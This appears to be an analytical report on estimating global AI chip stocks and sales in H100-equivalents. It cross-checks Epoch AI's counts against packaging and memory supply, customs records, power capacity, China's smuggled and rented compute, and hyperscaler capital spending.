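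The claim concerns the whole stock of chips, but sales in 2026 are a harder test because several of the missing programmes are growing quickly. A rough total for the counted designers is 33 million H100e in 2026:

- Nvidia: 23 million, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- TPUs: 7 million, from Broadcom's revenue of about $36 billion at TPU v7 prices.
- Huawei: 0.9 million.
- AMD: at least 0.9 million, if it only kept up its pace from late 2025.
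- Amazon: at least 0.8 million.

The missing chips would make up 10% of sales if they added about 3.6 million H100e.

**Broadcom makes custom chips for Meta, OpenAI and others.** Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Newer models are faster, and IEEE ComSoc reports that Meta plans a new generation about every six months through 2027. Broadcom's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the total computing power of these chips and OpenAI's new ones. Broadcom should earn about $46 billion from custom chips in calendar 2026, which leaves $10 billion after TPUs. At the $5,200 per H100e that Google pays for a TPU v7, that would buy about 2 million H100e. The true total is probably well below 2 million, because some of the $10 billion comes from Anthropic, which buys TPUs.

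**Other Chinese makers.** IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese companies in 2025. About 720,000 came from companies other than Huawei and Cambricon, including 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and 116,000 from Baidu's Kunlunxin. T-Head sold more than twice as many cards as Cambricon, which Epoch AI counts. If all 720,000 were as fast as a 910C, they would equal about 560,000 H100e, and doubling the volume in 2026 would give 1.1 million. The real total is probably much smaller. Elsewhere, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would leave about 220,000 H100e for everyone else in 2026.

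Microsoft's Maia 200 can do more than 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If its 8-bit rate is half that, each chip is worth about 2.5 H100e. Microsoft has not said how many it has installed.

Intel missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi chips in 2024, then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each equivalent to about one H100. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so it probably fell well short of the 2025 target.

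Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. Nvidia later took over much of Groq's business, so the Nvidia count may now include some Groq chips.

The table adds up generous figures for 2026. The Maia figure is invented, and the Intel figure is based on the assumption that Intel met its 2025 target a year late.

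| Chips left out | Generous 2026 figure |
|---|---|
| Broadcom's customers other than TPU buyers | 2.0 million H100e |
| Chinese makers other than Huawei and Cambricon | 1.1 million H100e |
| Microsoft Maia, if 100,000 chips | 0.25 million H100e |
| Intel Gaudi | 0.25 million H100e |
| Total, without Cerebras and other start-ups | 3.6 million H100e |

Even these generous figures barely reach 10% of the year's sales. Halving the Broadcom figure and using 0.2 million for the Chinese makers gives 1.7 million, or about 5%. The claim about the stock is safer. The counted designers will have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, so if the missing makers had sold another million before 2026, their share would be at most 8% on the generous figures. The claim is probably true, although it could fail for a single year's sales if Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes grow faster than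 Nvidia's.

The 10% claim does not cover consumer GPUs, which Epoch AI excludes as unsuited to major AI work. Epoch AI notes that gaming, professional and automotive chips bring in only about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. However, revenue is a poor guide to their computing power, because gaming GPUs usually cost much less per operation than data centre chips. For example, sales of 30 million gaming GPUs a year (an invented figure), each with a tenth of an H100's peak rate, would add 3 million H100e annually. Few of them would do large-scale AI work, because they have little memory and no fast links to one another.

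Excluding professional GPUs is harder to justify. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit rate and memory bandwidth, and says it would not be surprised if American AI laboratories were using the Nvidia chip to process prompts. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's 2026 count, but the professional GPUs that Nvidia sells outside its data centre segment are left out of the company's count.

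## Checks from components, customs records, power and demand

Most of the counts so far start from chip designers' revenue, so a wrong price or margin distorts the estimate of everything a designer sold. Researchers can test these counts against component supplies, customs records, electricity, and the amount of work that AI systems do. A check is weaker when researchers need the chip counts, or the prices behind them, to interpret the evidence.

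### Packaging and memory

TSMC assembles many chip packages at once on a round wafer and then cuts them apart. Its supply of CoWoS wafers therefore limits how many AI chips can exist:

packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share that work

Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset puts TSMC's capacity at about 39,000 of these wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 66,000 a year later. If capacity rose steadily between those dates, TSMC could have processed about 644,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI assigns 377,000 of them to Nvidia, 81,000 to Google and 55,000 to AMD. Those three companies and Amazon together used 87% of the total, which leaves about 47,000 wafers for Amazon.

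Based on Epoch AI's volumes, TSMC packaged about 1.2 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, including many that Amazon received in early 2026. Dividing that by 47,000 wafers gives about 26 working chips per wafer. At that rate, the 13% of capacity that the four designers did not use could have produced another 2.2 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's discarded January estimate of 2025 Trainium2 deliveries was only 900,000 higher than its current one, so a check against total packaging capacity would not have caught the mistake. Analysts' reports of how TSMC divides its capacity among customers are more useful, and Morgan Stanley's forecast of Trainium2 output, which relied on them, was about right.

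The next table gives each designer's share of the world supply in 2025. The Amazon figure for CoWoS is the remainder calculated above.

| Designer | CoWoS, Epoch AI | HBM by value, Epoch AI | HBM by value, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5% | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 8.6% | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% | 8% |
| All four | 87% | 90% | 95% |

The main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, because Blackwell chips carry much more memory and US export controls cut China's purchases. They used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced processor wafers, so the supply of those wafers doesn't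 give a useful upper limit on the chip count.

Spending on HBM sets a rough upper limit on AI chip sales. Epoch AI puts the world HBM market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy the memory for 2.6 million B300s, or 6.6 million H100e, compared with estimated sales of about 4 million H100e that quarter. At $20 per gigabyte, the limit falls to 4.9 million H100e. Outsiders can only estimate the memory price, so the limit is uncertain.

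Only the supply side of Epoch AI's comparison is independent of the designers' revenue. The supply figures come from reports of TSMC's capacity and from memory makers' disclosures, while Epoch AI calculates demand by multiplying its own sales estimates by the parts each chip needs. The comparison can show that a count is impossibly high, but a count that is too low would simply leave more capacity unexplained. In Epoch AI's simulation, the chance that the four designers needed more than the 2025 supply was close to zero for CoWoS and about 5% for HBM.

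Outside estimates of packaging use are a better test because they do not start from Epoch AI's counts. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. It estimated that Broadcom used 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 51,000 and 81,000 for TPUs. Broadcom also makes chips for Meta, which may explain part of the gap. If it does not, Epoch AI's TPU count could be too low.

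Component evidence also covers unsold chips, which a revenue count misses. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of an H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches other reports. This agreement supports both its cost estimates and the count. Reuters also reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Those chips had used memory and packaging but were not yet part of the 20 million H100e sold.

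The memory figures also reflect Chinese stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December, just before US controls began. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The unassigned share fell to 15% the next quarter.

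### Customs records

Customs records are the most independent evidence of where chips go, because governments collect them without using chipmakers' accounts. Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production in its AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026. In the explorer, the United States accounts for 72% of computing power since 2022 and China for about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself.

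Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, breaks down Epoch AI's figures by year. The US share was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was a little over half as fast as the world average.

To estimate chip shipments from customs records, researchers choose the tariff codes that cover AI hardware, subtract the goods each country re-exports, and convert the value of the rest into chips and then into H100e. They also add chips that never cross a border, such as most of Huawei's.

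No customs code covers AI chips alone, so it is difficult to choose which codes to use. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that US imports under the specific code for GPUs were far below what Nvidia's production would suggest. This is probably because most GPUs cross the border inside servers or on circuit boards, which have other codes.

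The economists therefore used three broader codes for servers, other computer units and computer parts. World trade under these codes came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, while Nvidia's data centre revenue over roughly the same six months was about $80 billion. Ordinary servers and gaming graphics cards make up part of the difference, and some machines are counted more than once because they cross several borders.

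Countries also classify the same goods differently. The United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes in July 2025. The United States put most of it under the server code, while Taiwan put more under each of the other two. Using only the server code would therefore give very different estimates from the two countries' records.

Re-exports through Mexico are a growing problem for checks based on customs records. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, led by servers. Mexico supplied 34.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, almost as much as Taiwan's 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.

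Suppose, with invented figures, that Mexico buys $10 billion of server boards from Taiwan and keeps $1 billion worth for its own data centres. Its factories build the other $9 billion into servers and sell them to the United States for $10.8 billion. Mexico's exports exceed its imports, so subtracting exports from imports would suggest that no chips stayed there. Before subtracting, researchers need to remove the value that Mexican factories added to the exports.

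Smugglers avoid accurate paperwork, so customs records show little of their trade. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 450 GPUs at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is about a thousand times larger.

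Customs data also show which country imported a chip, but not who uses it. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies may be renting many of them remotely.

The explorer is a good check on national shares but a weak one on the world total, because converting trade values into computing power requires chip prices and a product mix. An error in either could affect both the customs estimate and the revenue count.

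### Power

The best-known estimates of total AI power use are calculated from chip counts, so they are not an independent check on those counts. Business Today, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that AI data centres needed 29.6 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, including 11.8 GW for the chips. These figures match the results of Epoch AI's method, which multiplies the number of each type of chip by its thermal design power (TDP), adds up the results, and multiplies the total by 2.5.

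The factor of 2.5 between the two figures is therefore an assumption. It accounts for everything else in the building, including CPUs, storage, network switches, cooling and losses in power distribution. It also assumes peak operation, so 29.6 GW is the capacity the buildings would need, not their average consumption. For the same number of chips, a factor of 2 would give 23.6 GW and a factor of 3 would give 35.4 GW.

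Independent evidence would have to come from electricity data. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, but the number of chips at a site also depends on the chip model. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or 1.75 kilowatts with the factor of 2.5, so a 100-megawatt site could run 57,000 of them. Nvidia's GB200 is rated at up to 1,200 watts per GPU, so the same site could run only 33,000, but these would provide about 84,000 H100e. Uncertainty about one site can also distort a whole count, as uncertainty about Amazon's Indiana data centre did for Trainium2.

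By a rough comparison, the power check may become more useful in 2026. The main designers will sell about 33 million H100e this year. At about 500 watts per H100e, typical of Blackwell, and a factor of 2.5, those chips would need 41 GW. If 78% of them go to the United States, they would need 32 GW there, on top of about 21 GW for older chips.

The total of 53 GW is close to the 56 GW of US data centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Ordinary computing needs some of that capacity too. Either many chips sold this year will wait for power, or the factor of 2.5 is too high for new racks, or the chip count is too high. We can't tell which from this comparison. The gap between the two figures would be wider if the 56 GW covers only computing equipment and not cooling.

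### China's computing power

Estimates of China's total differ mainly because they cover different chips. A *New York Times* article excerpted by Chip Briefing gives Epoch AI's figure of 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, which excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms use abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

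| Source of computing power | H100e | Included in Epoch AI's 1.16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia and AMD chips | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | Yes |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 200,000 | No |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.16 million |

The two parts that Epoch AI includes add up to exactly its total because ChinaTalk took them from Epoch AI's data. The remaining 1.7 million H100e is new information, but most of it comes from the least certain estimates.

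#### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips change China's share but not the world total, since Nvidia had already sold them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its middle estimate is that the public cases represent a quarter of the total, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

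At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, some selling a few hundred chips a year and others many thousands. The median for this approach is 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gives the overall middle estimate of 660,000. The two approaches roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both rely on journalists' reports and share some cases.

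ChinaTalk's lower figure of about 450,000 partly reflects a different mix of chips. For 2025 it assumes 216,000 smuggled chips, equal to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes 280,000 chips, equal to 480,000 H100e, and it thinks a larger share were Blackwells. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers.

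Fernholz says Epoch AI estimated that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own report gives an estimate of 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million.

#### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China, in places such as Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimated the total at 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, based on known projects, tender documents and a multiplier for undiscovered projects. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

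Evidence from individual sites now supports an estimate of this size. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also found traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of six leading models from four Chinese developers. These traces are evidence that the developers used chips outside Epoch AI's 1.16 million, but they do not show how many, or whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

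ChinaTalk put remote access at more than a third of China's computing power in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. It had built a new model in between, so the drop does not mean that Chinese firms rented less. It now estimates that rented clusters suitable for training advanced models hold about 1.2 million H100e. The Institute for Progress gives similar proportions, with nearly a quarter of China's supply rented and another fifth smuggled, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Since 19 November, US rules have required licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial capacity to Chinese companies, so the rented share may fall.

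Rented chips also complicate comparisons between countries. A GPU in Johor counts towards Malaysia in customs data, towards its owner in an ownership count, and towards China in ChinaTalk's total, so adding these figures together would count it more than once.

#### The estimate from workloads

ChinaTalk published a companion estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from the work that China's AI systems do. He worked without seeing the supply figure, and his calculation has three steps:

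1. **Running models.** Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance need about 237,000 H100e working continuously. Inference chips work at about 55% of capacity, so China needs 431,000.
2. **Training models.** Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Each training chip works for four months a year at 80% of capacity, or 2,336 hours, so China needs 128,000.
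3. **The whole fleet.** Together these make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that 20% of the installed fleet is working at any time and divides by that share to get 2.8 million.

The match with the supply estimate is weak evidence, because the last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the preceding result by five. Corvino considers any divisor from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

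The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already allows for inference chips working at 55% of capacity and training clusters standing idle eight months a year. If 20% is the share of the fleet in use at any time, the calculation should divide only the capacity in use by 20%. That capacity is 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training.

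| Share of fleet at work | Corvino's method | Counting idle time once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Corvino makes the extra division because some chips are in reserve, in transit or not yet online. That is fair, but it justifies a smaller adjustment than dividing by 20%.

Corvino's workload estimates are uncertain too. He assumes that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much AI as American ones, and he is least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e running continuously, about 30 times his estimate for all inference.

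The conversion rate may explain much of that gap. In the SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek R1, B200s in a 72-GPU rack produced the equivalent of nearly 6 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that speed, 140 trillion tokens a day would need only about 1 million H100e. A demand estimate can therefore show that a supply figure is the right order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1.16 million from 2.8 million.

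Official Chinese figures for computing capacity are similar in size to ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China, though it is unclear which machines the official figures cover. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025 and an IDC forecast of 1,037 quintillion by the end of the year. The forecast is equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s at the H100's 16-bit rate. A ChinaTalk reader cited a government speech that put the total at 1,590 quintillion by the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100s if the speech used 16-bit rates. ChinaTalk's own figures add up to 1.8 million H100e, or about 1.4 million without smuggled chips.

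## Matching chip counts to chip revenue and infrastructure spending

Chip counts also have to fit the money that companies report earning and spending. Three sums for 2025 can each pass for "spending on AI hardware", and the largest is more than twice the smallest:

- Nvidia's data centre business earned about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, roughly $162 billion from compute and $32 billion from networking. A chip designer's revenue covers its chips and whatever it sells with them.
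- Buyers worldwide paid $318 billion for AI servers and storage, according to IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026). That is the price of whole machines, including the assembler's margin.
- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five US companies with the largest data centre fleets (often called hyperscalers), spent about $440 billion on capital expenditure, or capex. This includes buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses.

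Epoch AI also publishes a chip cost, which is the number of chips multiplied by the price the final customer pays. It leaves out servers, networks and buildings. The quarterly figures add up to about $193 billion for 2025, almost the same as Nvidia's data centre revenue. The match is a coincidence, because Epoch AI's total covers every maker's chips, while Nvidia's revenue covers its own chips and networking.

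### From chips to complete servers in 2025

The next table's figures for the first half of the year come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, with the Trainium2 count lowered to its revised level. The figures for the second half come from a later Epoch AI table of what buyers spent on each chip.

| Designer | Cost of AI chips sold in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $153 billion |
| Huawei | $15 billion |
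| Google | $14 billion |
| AMD | $7 billion |
| Amazon | $4 billion |
| Total | $193 billion |

Epoch AI derived its Nvidia chip count from the same revenue and prices used in the Nvidia row, so the row is not an independent check on that count. The $153 billion is below Nvidia's $162 billion of compute revenue mainly because Epoch AI excludes software and cloud services, and because the two figures cover years that start a month apart.

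The Huawei row is probably too high. It assumes prices of $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C, twice what Huawei's reported $7.5 billion of AI chip revenue implies for the same number of chips.

In February 2026, IDC forecast AI infrastructure spending of $334 billion for 2025 (Fernandez, 2026, *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*). According to IT-Online, this included $254 billion in the United States and $39.1 billion in China. IDC's final figure, two months later, was 5% lower at $318 billion. Servers make up about 98% of that figure and storage the rest, so it apparently excludes network switches bought separately.

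Chips made up about 61% of IDC's total, but the prices of individual machines suggest a higher share. In SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate, GPUs accounted for 72% of the price of an eight-GPU H100 server. The share is about 80% for a GB300 rack at the price Apple reportedly paid. At those shares, $193 billion of chips would imply $240 billion to $270 billion of servers, which is $50 billion to $80 billion less than IDC counted.

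Nvidia's accounts show how much its customers paid it, so uncounted Nvidia chips can't explain this gap. Storage explains about $8 billion, and chips that Epoch AI leaves out, such as Alibaba's and Meta's, explain some more. IDC also mentions AI servers without accelerators, but they were probably a small part, since IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) attributes all $87.6 billion of that quarter's server spending to accelerated platforms. IDC may also value the servers that Google and Amazon build for themselves well above what those companies pay for the parts.

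### From servers to capital expenditure

IDC's total covers every buyer in the world, while the capex figure covers five companies, so the bridge has to remove the other buyers before it adds buildings. The five companies bought about 57% of Nvidia's chips outside China, all the TPUs and Trainiums, and most of AMD's Instincts. Those chips cost roughly $108 billion, or 56% of the world total. Applying the same share to IDC's servers gives the following:

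| Step | 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | $193 billion |
| Plus other server parts, storage and assemblers' margins | $125 billion |
| AI servers and storage worldwide (IDC) | $318 billion |
| Minus purchases by everyone except the five | $140 billion |
| AI servers and storage bought by the five | $178 billion |
| Plus buildings, power, networks, ordinary servers and warehouses | $262 billion |
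| Capex of the five | $440 billion |

The $125 billion and the $262 billion are the amounts needed to reach the next total, not measured figures. The $262 billion looks plausible. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Google as saying that 35% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to data centres and 65% to servers and networking. In the same quarter, about 35% of Amazon's capex was outside its cloud division.

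If those proportions also held for all five in 2025, Amazon's other businesses would account for $46 billion of the $262 billion and buildings for about $138 billion. That would leave $78 billion for networks, ordinary servers and equipment not yet in use.

AI chips therefore made up only about a quarter of the five companies' capex. Dividing their whole capex by the price of a GPU would give about four times as many chips as they bought, before allowing for cheaper chips such as TPUs.

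### The same comparison for 2026

The inputs for 2026 are partly forecasts. Nvidia's data centre revenue from February to October was $272 billion. If the company's forecast for the next quarter holds and compute makes up 76 to 80% of data centre revenue, its chips will bring in about $285 billion in the calendar year. TPUs should add about $36 billion, and AMD, Huawei and Amazon perhaps $30 billion together.

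| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, all makers | $193 billion | about $350 billion | 81% |
| AI servers and storage (IDC) | $318 billion | $497 billion, forecast in July | 56% |
| Hyperscaler capex (Vanguard) | $416 billion | $777 billion, consensus | 87% |

The capex row comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Its 2025 total is lower than the sum of the companies' own figures, probably because it leaves out some leases. Its 2026 figure is consistent with the companies' guidance, which Fitzgerald totals at $720 billion to $740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, up from about $640 billion in January. Oracle's spending would add to that total.

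IDC's forecast grows much more slowly than the other two rows. It predates Nvidia's last two sets of results, so it may be too low. Spending was flat at $89.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although Nvidia's compute revenue rose about 18% between its January and April quarters. To reach $497 billion for the year, buyers would need to spend an average of $136 billion in each remaining quarter.

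However, a forecast of $497 billion would make chips 70% of the total, which is closer than 2025's 61% to the share implied by the prices of individual machines. So the 2025 figure could instead be the outlier.

Nvidia's revenue can appear to exceed worldwide spending on GPU servers because the two figures cover different periods and products. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), which reports a separate IDC series, puts GPU server sales at $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89.0 billion in its quarter to July, but that quarter ended a month later, and about a fifth of the revenue came from networking. Nvidia's chip revenue for April to June was closer to $67 billion, or 77% of the server total, which is about the share that machine prices imply.

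Some of the growth in capex in 2026 also added no computing power. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributes part of the increase in capex plans to supply constraints, particularly in memory. Memory made up 63% of the main designers' spending on chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. When memory prices rise, companies spend more on the same number of chips.

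### Why the sums do not match by company or quarter

Because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, a cloud company may record its purchase in a later quarter than Nvidia records the sale. The buyers in Nvidia's accounts are often not the final owners. According to Epoch AI, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

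Capex is ambiguous because some totals include equipment acquired through finance leases, while others count only cash purchases. For the third quarter of 2025, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $113 billion for four companies. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) gives $105.8 billion for five, including Oracle. The five-company total is smaller, probably because it leaves out leases.

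The gap was narrower in 2026. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for four companies in the first nine months, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports $496.7 billion of spending on property and equipment.

Leasing also distorts comparisons of capex between companies. Oracle leases its data centres and pays nothing until the owner delivers them, so the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar of Google's. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Most of that cost will not appear in Meta's capex during construction.

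Companies also pay for land, buildings and grid connections long before the chips arrive, so part of a rise in capex goes toward next year's chips. They commit to purchases even earlier. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. Neither sum is capex yet, and adding them to capex would count some purchases twice once Google pays for them.

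Some of Google's chips may never enter its capex. Google told investors it was building up inventory for sales of TPU systems, and companies normally record goods for resale as inventory rather than capital equipment. Comparing Broadcom's TPU sales with Google's capex would therefore leave some chips unaccounted for.

Buyers outside the five companies add substantially to total spending. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. CoreWeave planned $30 billion to $35 billion. With the five companies' $777 billion, the total is about $900 billion, consistent with Epoch AI's remark that AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year. Nvidia also attributes 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that strengthen a country's own AI capacity, mostly outside the large US companies.

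#### Renting and double counting

Adding AI companies' cloud bills to cloud providers' capex would count much of the same hardware twice. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI. Most of that money paid for the use of chips that Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google or CoreWeave had already bought. The error is growing, as Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

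Capex totals can also count the same servers twice when one cloud company rents from another, as Microsoft does from smaller providers and Meta does from Google and CoreWeave. Suppose a provider buys $10 billion of servers and rents them to a larger company, which records the contract as an $11 billion finance lease. Together, the two companies would report $21 billion of capex for $10 billion of servers.

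Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids the problem by assigning each GPU to its owner or operator, never to a tenant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* similarly credits rented chips to the cloud company.

Rental bills are still useful for estimating how much computing power a tenant uses. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's cloud spending into H100e using rental prices from the same period and got 1.64 million for the end of 2025. That is close to its main estimate of 1.7 million, which is based on OpenAI's electrical capacity.

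### What a dollar buys

Even exact figures for chip spending would be a poor guide to computing power, because the price per H100e varies so much. The table uses Epoch AI's middle price for each chip in 2025.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $11,400 | 0.15 | $76,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,700 | 1.00 | $25,700 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,200 | 2.53 | $17,100 |
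| Nvidia GB200 | $37,200 | 2.53 | $14,700 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,200 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

With the full range of GB300 prices, an H100e costs between $15,000 and $19,400. It costs between $4,200 and $6,300 on a TPU v7.

Most of the gap in price per H100e between Nvidia's and Google's chips is profit. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e, and a TPU v7 costs about $5,000, or $2,100 per H100e. Production costs per H100e therefore differ by less than 20%, while prices differ almost threefold.

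Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is about 75%, and the prices above imply a margin of more than 80% on a GB200. Broadcom's margin on a TPU v7 is about 58%, and Amazon's design partners have even lower margins.

The comparison makes in-house chips look somewhat cheaper than they are. Nvidia's price has to cover its engineers and software, but Google and Amazon pay their chip teams separately, presumably as research spending, so the price of a TPU or a Trainium doesn't include those costs.

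The H100e unit is also part of the explanation for some chips. The H20 looks very expensive at $76,000 per H100e, but its buyers were paying for memory bandwidth, which the unit doesn't count, and US export rules left them few alternatives. The unit also leaves out the GB300's extra memory and 4-bit speed. Epoch AI rates the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times the H100's, while the prices above give only 1.5 times at 8 bits. Counting the GB300's 4-bit speed would account for nearly all of the difference.

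In the last quarter of 2025, shares of spending differed substantially from shares of computing power. The H100e figures come from Voronoi, and the TPU spending estimate is partly inferred from them.

| Designer | Spending | Share of spending | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $48.2 billion | 80% | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | about $4.7 billion | 8% | 976,000 | 22% |
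| Amazon | $1.3 billion | 2% | 221,000 | 5% |

Epoch AI's figures for Google's 2025 TPU purchases add up to about 2.8 million H100e. Dividing Google's spending on those TPUs, about $14 billion, by the GB300's price per H100e would give about 0.8 million.

Growth in spending also understates growth in computing power, because each generation of chips makes computing cheaper. Between the first and last quarters of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose by about 48%, while the computing power bought rose by about 76%. The average price of an H100e fell from roughly $15,800 to $13,300.

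### Assigning Nvidia's sales to owners

Capex helps to show who bought the chips, though it can't show how many exist. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's remarks to investors. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta.

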